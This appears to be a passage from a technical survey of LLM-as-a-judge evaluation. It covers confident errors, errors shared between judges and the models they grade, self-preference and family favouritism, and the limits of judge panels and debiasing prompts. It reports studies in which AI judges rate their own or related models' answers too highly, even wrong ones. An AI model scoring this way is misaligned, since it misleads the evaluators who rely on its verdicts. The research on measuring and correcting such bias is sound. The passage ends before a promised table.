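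Selective judging can account for confident errors that appear in the calibration set, but it does so by accepting fewer verdicts. A judge that is wrong on 15% of even its most confident verdicts will rarely meet a 10% error limit at any confidence threshold. The greater danger is that confident errors become more common after calibration. Li and colleagues found that when JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 1.5% of the time if the better answer was more elaborately written, but 7.9% of the time if the worse answer was the more elaborate one.

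They also tested thresholds for sending JEV's doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge. With one threshold, chosen on 96 labelled pairs, JEV and GPT-5.6 Sol together were 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench. In a later test on two new tasks, they used 100 labels from each and a more cautious rule. JEV and GPT-6 Astra together matched the 90.2% accuracy of GPT-6 Astra alone, but JEV sent it 74% of the pairs, so the combination saved only a quarter of the cost.

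A stronger judge can correct a confident error only if it receives the case and doesn't make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three other judges repeated 82 of JEV's 83 confident errors.

Using disagreement within a panel of judges as a warning sign has the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) therefore combines disagreement with other signals, such as whether verdicts change when the answers swap places. On HaluEval, the panel's majority verdict was wrong 19.4% of the time overall, and still wrong 7.9% of the time in the half of cases that the method rated safest.

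People therefore need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts as well as the doubtful ones. If they check 200 confident verdicts and find ten mistakes, the error rate among all of them is about 5%, give or take three percentage points.

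## What happens when the judge and the model make the same mistakes?

A judge's confident errors are hardest to catch when the model makes them too. If the judge would have said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and has no source or reference answer to check against, it will accept that answer from the model, perhaps as confidently as it accepts correct ones. These shared errors raise the model's score. They also make the judge's sensitivity and specificity vary between models, so a correction based on one model's answers is less reliable for another.

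### Two equally accurate models with different scores

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, and each gets 700 right. The judge answers every question itself, gets 800 right, and accepts a model's answer if it matches the judge's own.

The judge's errors are unrelated to model A's. The judge gets 80% of the questions right whether or not A does, and when both are wrong, they pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. When model B gets a question wrong, the judge also gets it wrong half the time, and in those cases they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time.

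| | Verdict | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | accept | 560 | 650 |
| Model right, judge wrong | reject | 140 | 50 |
| Both wrong, same option | accept | 20 | 90 |
| Both wrong, different options | reject | 40 | 60 |
| Model wrong, judge right | reject | 240 | 150 |
| Raw score | | 58% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Specificity | | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Model B scores 16 points higher than A but is no more accurate. The judge accepts 70 more wrong answers and 90 more right answers from B than from A. It accepts more right answers because its total number of errors is fixed at 200. If 150 of those errors fall on questions that B gets wrong, only 50 can fall on questions that B gets right. Shared errors therefore lower specificity and raise sensitivity, and both changes raise the raw score.

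The usual summary figures would not show the problem. The judge agrees with correct human labels on 84% of A's answers and 86% of B's, and its kappa is 0.66 for A and 0.65 for B. B's raw score is also closer to the true 70% than A's is, because the wrong answers the judge accepts more than offset the right ones it rejects.

### Why one model's error rates cannot correct another's score

Suppose people label A's answers, and the evaluator uses the resulting error rates to correct B's score. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives

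(0.74 + 0.933 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.933 − 1) = 0.92

so B appears to be right 92% of the time, when it is right 70% of the time. The raw score was four points too high, and the corrected score is 22 points too high. The same mistake in the other direction, correcting A's score with B's error rates, gives about 45%.

Fiedler derives a formula for this error:

error = [accuracy × difference in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy) × difference in specificity] / J

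Each difference is the rate for the model being corrected minus the borrowed rate, and J is also calculated from the borrowed rates. For model B, the formula gives (0.7 × 0.129 + 0.3 × 0.233) / 0.733 = 0.16 / 0.733, or 22 points. The 16 points in the numerator are the gap between the two raw scores. The whole gap counts as a difference in accuracy after the correction, and dividing by J enlarges it.

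In Fiedler's biology test, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly and had a raw score of 70%. Correcting that score with the judge's error rates on Qwen lowered it to 24%. Because the judge was harsher on Gemma than on Qwen, the corrected score was too low, the opposite of the error in the worked example.

The problem also affects recent judges. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied 35 coding agents, language models that edit software. Each agent tried to fix the same 250 software faults, and automated tests showed whether its changes worked. Three judges read each fault report and the agent's changes, but not the test results. For 20 pairs of successive agent versions, Li used the judges' error rates on the older version to correct the newer version's score.

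| Judge | Failed fixes accepted: median agent | Failed fixes accepted: range across agents | Average error in comparing versions, raw | The same error after borrowed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 8–95% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 10–90% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 2–69% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The borrowed correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Part of the added error came from noise, because these judges had a low J and the formula divides every chance error by J. But when Li simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through. On the answers it graded, the correction raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

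All three judges were more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a more capable agent, even when Li compared failures on the same task. The average rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' tendency to accept its failed fixes was 0.82. In a follow-up on the same 250 faults with eight configurations of different agent software, the correlation was 0.94. Stronger agents may make mistakes that the judges would also make, or their failures may simply look more convincing. Li's data are consistent with both explanations.

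A judge's error rates can also differ between models for reasons unrelated to shared beliefs. In a test of customer-service agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 9 percentage points more of the retail tasks than GPT-4o, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. Under the written policy, an agent should not use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude often did, but this did not affect its official score. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in almost a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations, and in none of its explanations for rejecting GPT-4o's.

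### How often do models share errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. The answers come from two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models on Stanford University's HELM and the other covering 349 on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the paper reports how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

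On HELM, the average was 60%, the figure used for model B. Picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Almost every pair of models was above the chance level.

When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were more accurate overall. On HELM, this agreement rate was about 13.5 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for an average pair. On Hugging Face, the difference was 5 points. These estimates control for whether the two models came from the same company, and the Hugging Face estimate also controls for whether they had the same architecture.

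Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Chance agreement is 33% only if all wrong options are equally tempting, but a question writer may include one that most people who don't know the answer would choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that accurate models may choose the closer ones more often.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

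CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds the products. If one model gives two options 70% and 30% and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The evaluator then averages over all questions. Expected agreement is what two models with unrelated errors would reach. If a and b are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has k options, it is

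expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)

In the worked example, where each system gives one definite answer, the expected agreement between the judge and either model is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.58. The observed agreement equals the raw score, because the judge accepts an answer exactly when it matches the judge's own. CAPA is therefore 0 for model A and (0.74 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.38 for model B.

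Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. CAPA already adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, so the rise suggests that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

### Do judges give similar models higher scores?

Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. The judges scored most models less accurate than themselves too high, especially those from the same company, and scored more accurate models too low.

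In the worked example, a perfect model would score only 80%, because the judge would reject its right answers to the 200 questions that the judge got wrong. A model that copied all the judge's answers would score 100% despite being right on only 80% of the questions. If the judge's errors were unrelated to the models' errors, the judge would underrate every model that is right more than 25% of the time. An inflated score for a model above that level is therefore a sign that the model and the judge share errors.

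In practice, judges usually mark an answer without writing out their own and checking for a match. Goel and colleagues tested a setup closer to this, with nine judges and 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

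The average correlation between CAPA and the judges' scores was 0.84. That figure exaggerates the effect of similarity, because the more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges and deserved higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of the relationship that accuracy can explain. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine judges, so similar models still received higher scores than their accuracy would predict. The control is imperfect because it uses accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the questions, and a model may do relatively better or worse when answering in its own words.

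The effect can change a ranking. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, scored the smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B had been right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

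### Do newer models still share errors?

Kim et al. and Goel et al. mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier, but later studies have found shared errors in newer ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that a program could grade. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of older tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. In the worked example, the correlation for model B and its judge is 0.49, which is not extreme by comparison. Chen's correlation measures whether two models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer.

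Chen also gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17. Faults in the answer key or the grading program may explain some of these failures. On graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same question more often when they had to answer in their own words than when they chose an option.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) includes an exploratory comparison of Claude and GPT models in three size tiers. In the two smaller tiers, models from the two companies chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

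Models can also agree with one another more than with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three newer models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5) diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Each pair of models had a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but the models' kappas with the agreed human labels were only 0.52 to 0.60. These diagnoses leave more room for interpretation than facts do, so the models may have all interpreted the categories in a similar way that differed from the people's.

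*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77 on average, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But a forecasting error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, so a surprising event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. The comparison would be fairer if the human figures came from the same questions.

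None of these newer studies repeats Goel and colleagues' test of whether judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. So the evidence that models share errors is more recent than the evidence on how much this affects judges.

### Why do models make the same mistakes?

The judge and the model may make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on much of the same public text. Models can also inherit mistakes through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Popular misconceptions may be another cause, because they appear in text that nearly every model learns from. These causes overlap, since one model might learn a misconception from a web page and another might learn it from the first model's answers.

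Kim and colleagues' results show that a shared company or architecture only partly explains why models make the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. But pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, roughly three times the chance level. Most of the agreement above chance must come from something that models have in common across companies.

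Distillation across companies could contribute to these shared mistakes, but outsiders rarely know which models a developer used. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Goel and colleagues excluded comparisons within a company to avoid counting such links, but distillation between companies could still have affected their results. They also found a stronger trend towards similarity among models with further training to follow instructions. Developers often use other models' outputs at that stage, so distillation is a plausible explanation, though the analysis did not test it.

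The tests themselves can also create agreement. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the models' consistency came from the position of the options. Errors in an answer key have a similar effect, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same mistake. This would happen more often with accurate models, which could produce some of the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found.

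Errors in the answer key probably don't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on several datasets, including simple statements with almost no labelling errors. The models' errors on these statements still had an average correlation of 0.28.

Sometimes several systems fail because they lack the same information. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes four systems that searched company filings for certain financial limits in loan agreements. All four missed the limit in an estimated one in eight of the filings that stated one. The study examined 16 of these shared misses and found none in which the systems had received the relevant clause and overlooked it. A judge that received the same incomplete text would probably have missed the limits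 too, whatever its training.

The available data are often not enough to separate these causes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists four possible reasons for its judges' shared errors: shared training, overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions and a reluctance to give top marks. It concludes that its results fit any of them. Comparing models' wrong answers with those of people who took the same test would help identify popular misconceptions and tempting options. Separating the effects of training data from those of distillation would require models with known training histories.

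### Can an evaluator find shared errors without labels?

Gorbett and colleagues studied a simple case in which two models judge the same claims. Suppose they accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and r is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p1 × p2 + r × √[p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2)]

The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer "yes" too often, both models in an average pair accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. Unrelated errors would account for 9.3 of those percentage points, and correlation added the other 4. A more accurate judge can therefore reduce shared errors even if the correlation stays the same.

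Calculating these figures requires labels, but an evaluator can find some shared errors without them by giving both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is false.

The check misses errors that two models make consistently. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller" when the reverse is true, their verdicts look the same as those of two models that are right about a different pair of numbers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to determine from unlabelled verdicts how often this happens. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but contradictions could prove errors in only 2% to 11%. An evaluator can therefore use the check to show that shared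 errors exist, but not that they are rare.

### Calibrating each pair of judge and model

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for every model it grades. People label a random sample of each model's answers, and the evaluator uses each model's labels to correct only that model's score. In the worked example, this correction brings both models' scores back to 70% on average.

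Shared errors do little further harm once the human labels are for answers from the model being measured. With 200 labels for each model, an unlimited number of judge verdicts and tuned prediction-powered inference, the 95% margin of error would be ±4.7 points for model A and ±4.8 for model B, compared with ±6.4 using human labels alone.

The main drawback is that people have to label answers from every model. Ten models with 200 labels each require 2,000 labels, and each new version of a model requires another 200. For short answers, one label can sometimes serve several models. If three models answer "Sydney" to the same question, a person has to label that answer only once.

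If the judge has similar error rates on several models, an evaluator could save labels by using the same estimate of those rates for all of them. Fiedler points out that checking whether the rates are similar requires labels from each model, which reduces the saving.

A judge may also save few labels when researchers compare two versions of a model. In Li's coding test, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates was 14.9 points wide when based on 80 tasks with known outcomes for both versions. Adding the judge's verdicts narrowed it only to 14.2 points. The two versions mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so there were few differences for the judge to detect.

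Calibration also fails if the labels contain the same mistakes the judge makes. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that estimates of shared error are then wrong with no visible sign. It proposes a way to measure how much the errors overlap, but the method's statistical assumptions failed on every real panel of judges in the paper's tests.

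### Giving the judge outside evidence

Giving the judge a source or reference answer can prevent shared errors, rather than correct for them afterwards. Suppose this evidence prevents four out of five of the judge's mistakes in the worked example, both where it would have accepted a wrong answer and where it would have rejected a right one. The judge now accepts 672 of model A's right answers and 4 of its wrong ones, for a raw score of 67.6%. It accepts 690 of model B's right answers and 18 of its wrong ones, for a raw score of 70.8%. The gap between the two equally accurate models shrinks from 16 points to about three.

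Correcting one model's score with another model's error rates would then also distort the result less. Correcting B's new score with A's new error rates gives 73%, compared with 92% when the judge relied on its own knowledge.

A reference answer can be reused for every model, but calibration requires people to label each model's answers separately. If a reference costs as much as a label, writing references for 1,000 questions costs the same as labelling 200 answers from each of five models. References may therefore save money for an evaluator who expects to test many models, though some labels are still needed to check how the judge applies the references.

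A judge that uses web search doesn't need written references, but it has to search and read before every verdict. Searching also can't correct a misconception the judge shares with the model if the pages it finds repeat that misconception.

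## Does a judge from another company, or a panel, remove the bias?

Evaluators who have no sources or reference answers often try easier ways to reduce a judge's mistakes, such as choosing a judge from a different company than the model being tested or letting several judges vote. Both methods are meant to counter self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. Voting is also meant to cancel out the judges' individual mistakes.

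### Early evidence of self-preference

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often six models won head-to-head comparisons when judged by three language models and by people. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some of their competitors. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real. A controlled test was difficult because they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

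*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the causes of this bias that two papers proposed in 2024. Panickssery and colleagues found that judges can recognise their own summaries of news articles and tend to favour them. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores than people do to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose wording the model can easily predict. A model can usually predict its own wording easily, so it could favour its own answers without recognising them.

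### Are the judge's own answers simply better?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are right. Suppose a judge answers 90% of questions correctly and a competitor 60%, with unrelated errors. When only one of them is right, it is the judge in six cases out of seven. Even if the judge evaluated answers perfectly, it would choose its own in 86% of those cases.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by using mathematics, multiple-choice and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When only one of the two mathematics answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of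 the time in mathematics and 73% on the multiple-choice questions.

For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes taking the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracting a "gold" judgement of that answer's quality. Other language models supply the gold judgements, so the method depends on their accuracy.

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one may not be favouring its own work. If it could not solve the problem, it may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. The table gives the average probability that judges assigned to choosing the wrong or worse answer.

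| Judge and task | Its own answer | Another model's answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 62% | 43% | +19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 26% | 16% | +10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21% | 25% | −4 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 |

Across all the tests, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. The remaining self-preference was largest in bigger models, especially those in the Qwen2.5 series. GPT-4 was less likely to choose a worse summary if it had written that summary than if another model had. But each row of the table is based on only 45 to 59 examples, and two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are.

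This control matters more for rankings than for accuracy scores. A judge that would choose another model's wrong answer 43% of the time is unreliable even without self-preference, and it will overrate many models besides its own.

### Self-preference in newer models

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and one another's answers against criteria that a program could check. Some criteria were instructions such as "no commas", and the others were tests that code had to pass. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

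On the instructions, nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly higher than chance would explain. On the code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, gpt-oss-120b's was 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, while the largest Gemma and Qwen models showed no clear self-preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts right, so a judge can be accurate overall and still be strongly biased in the verdicts it gets wrong.

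GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest of four groups of problems, so difficulty alone does not explain it. A shared error might, since the same model writes and judges the code and may misread the problem the same way both times.

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models on 620 questions that practising physicians had asked. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality cancels out.

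| Judge | Competing answers it ranked below its own | Places closer to first than the other judges put its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 0.3 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.2 places. Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges also ranked that answer highly, so the gap was only about one place. The two Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, but still placed them higher than the other judges did. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study cannot show which judges' rankings were more accurate.

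Hiding the models' names did little to prevent the bias. On 200 of the questions, the average was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The judges were probably responding to something in the text, such as its style or reasoning.

### What changes with a judge from another company?

A judge can also favour related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older families of open models, with no judge assessing its own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three. Switching to a different model from the same company may therefore leave much of the bias in place.

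Measuring a judge's bias toward its own family requires comparing different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so when Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared to favour its family by 16 points and Yi not at all. After correction for this difference, each judge favoured its own family by 7.6 points.

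Familiar wording may explain part of this preference. On average, the judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Adding this familiarity to the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The study did not experimentally vary the wording, so it does not prove that familiarity caused the preference.

A judge from an unrelated company avoids this favouritism, but it can still make mistakes that raise every model's score. Suppose models A and B are both right half the time, and a judge from A's company accepts 90% of right answers from either model. If it accepts 40% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, A scores 65% and B scores 60%. An outside judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from both models would give each 60%. The models would correctly tie, but both scores would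 be ten points too high.

An unrelated judge can be hard to find. A leaderboard may include models from every major company, and Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges also favour models trained on data the judges generated. Even judges from different companies share many factual errors with the models they grade.

### How many independent votes does a panel have?

A panel reduces the effect of self-preference because each judge has only one vote. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. On instructions that a program could check, the panel reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. FACTS Grounding also uses several judges and averages their scores.

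The benefit depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges have errors of the same variance, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of one judge. With m independent judges, it would be 1 / m times that of one judge. Setting these equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

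With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. The table shows how quickly correlation limits the value of extra judges.

| Number of judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 5 | 2 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

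The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An evaluator without labels can't tell which judge is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice. A 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues recommended panels of smaller models, but it compared its panel with the average judge rather than the best one.

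Using judges from a wider range of companies did not solve the problem. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.93. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

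Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous questions, on which people also disagree. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges even on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Kohli also found that the judges were equivalent to about two independent ones when they chose the better of two answers. The study did not test fact-checking, where correlations may differ.

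### When every judge is too lenient

A vote may not remove a leniency that the judges share, even if their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three independent judges with the running example's error rates would accept 97% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. The panel would make fewer mistakes than one judge, but the raw score would fall only from 60% to 59%, because the vote removes wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances.

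If independent judges each accept more than half of wrong answers, a majority vote accepts even more of them. Three independent judges that each accept 75% of wrong answers would together accept 84%, and nine would accept 95%.

*Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore, found this problem in judges. According to the research team's project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. They accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. A model's general ranking did not predict how well it judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback.

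The researchers compared several ways to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table gives each method's largest error, in percentage points.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Reject if at least 4 of 14 judges reject | 2.8 |
| Regression using human labels | 1.2 |

The veto works because judges rarely reject anything, so a few rejections are strong evidence that the feedback is invalid. Suppose 14 independent judges each rejected 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback. About 48% of the invalid feedback would get four or more rejections, compared with only 0.2% of the valid feedback. Only about 1% of the invalid feedback would be rejected by a majority. The veto was also less affected by missing verdicts, which mattered because nearly 10% of the judges' outputs were missing or unusable.

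The right number of vetoes depends on how lenient the judges are. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, as in the running example, a veto by 4 of 14 would reject about 4% of right answers even if the judges' mistakes were independent, and more if their mistakes tended to coincide. An evaluator therefore needs human labels to choose the number of vetoes and check it.

The regression used human labels more directly. It estimated each judge's sensitivity and specificity from labelled feedback written by five models, then used them to correct the estimate for a new model. The labelling took people about 200 hours. This approach relies on each judge's error rates carrying over between models, an assumption that failed badly in Li's tests of coding agents. The approach worked here, but people had labelled feedback from only six models, so there was little data to test that assumption.

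### Do different kinds of judge make different mistakes?

A panel would be more useful if its judges made mistakes on different answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether ordinary language-model judges and decision models, which write no reasoning, differ in this way. It compared two decision models, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged the same 5,003 human-labelled pairs of a text and a criterion, such as a learner's essay and its grammar.

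On 84 of JEV's most confident errors, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were unrelated. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Taking the median of the judges' verdicts never did significantly better than using the best single judge.

Sending JEV's doubtful verdicts to one of the three inexpensive judges didn't help much either. It raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold in hindsight. It mainly saved money, because the language-model judges cost at least 16 times as much as either decision model.

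Some of the apparent errors are debatable. JEV made 72 confident errors on texts that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed among themselves on 62 of them. A judge with a different design doesn't necessarily have different training. The Decider is a further-trained version of a Qwen model, and its published training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the data.

### Can a prompt remove the bias?

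Prompts that warn a judge about its biases can reduce some of them. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on seven biases, including preferences for longer answers, confident wording and neat formatting. In one test, they added invented citations to wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 79% of the time with a standard prompt and 91% when the prompt warned it about such appeals to authority. For the weakest judge, Gemma 4 26B, the warning raised the figure from 51% to 75%.

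The warnings helped less with other biases. They improved the result in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, changed nothing in one, and made it slightly worse in seven. Having the judge review its first verdict for signs of the bias improved the result in 20 of the 21. But the warnings worked better against false authority, correcting 62 of the 106 cases that Opus had got wrong, while the review corrected 28.

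These gains may not carry over to ordinary grading. In the citation test, only wrong answers had invented citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. Outside the test, right answers often cite sources too. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, so a judge may have already learned the relevant facts in training. A warning can help the judge use those facts, but it can't supply any that the judge hasn't learned.

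In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested prompts that structure the judge's work without naming a bias. The most successful method combined a list of criteria with step-by-step reasoning and ran each comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the small gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. The answers people preferred may not have been the accurate ones.

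Neither study shows that such prompts remove self-preference. Yin and colleagues did not include it among their seven biases, and Soumik's main results do not measure the prompts' effect on it. Self-preference may be harder to counter with a warning than other biases, because a judge can look for citations or extra length but may not be able to identify which features of an answer resemble its own writing. Chen and colleagues found that asking for more reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but with Roytburg and colleagues' control, it reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

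### Why agreement does not show that judges are accurate

Several judges can give the same verdict because they made the same mistake, so their agreement does not by itself confirm the verdict. Suppose two judges, each with the running example's error rates, grade the same 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones. The table shows what happens as the correlation between their errors rises, when that correlation is the same for right and wrong answers.

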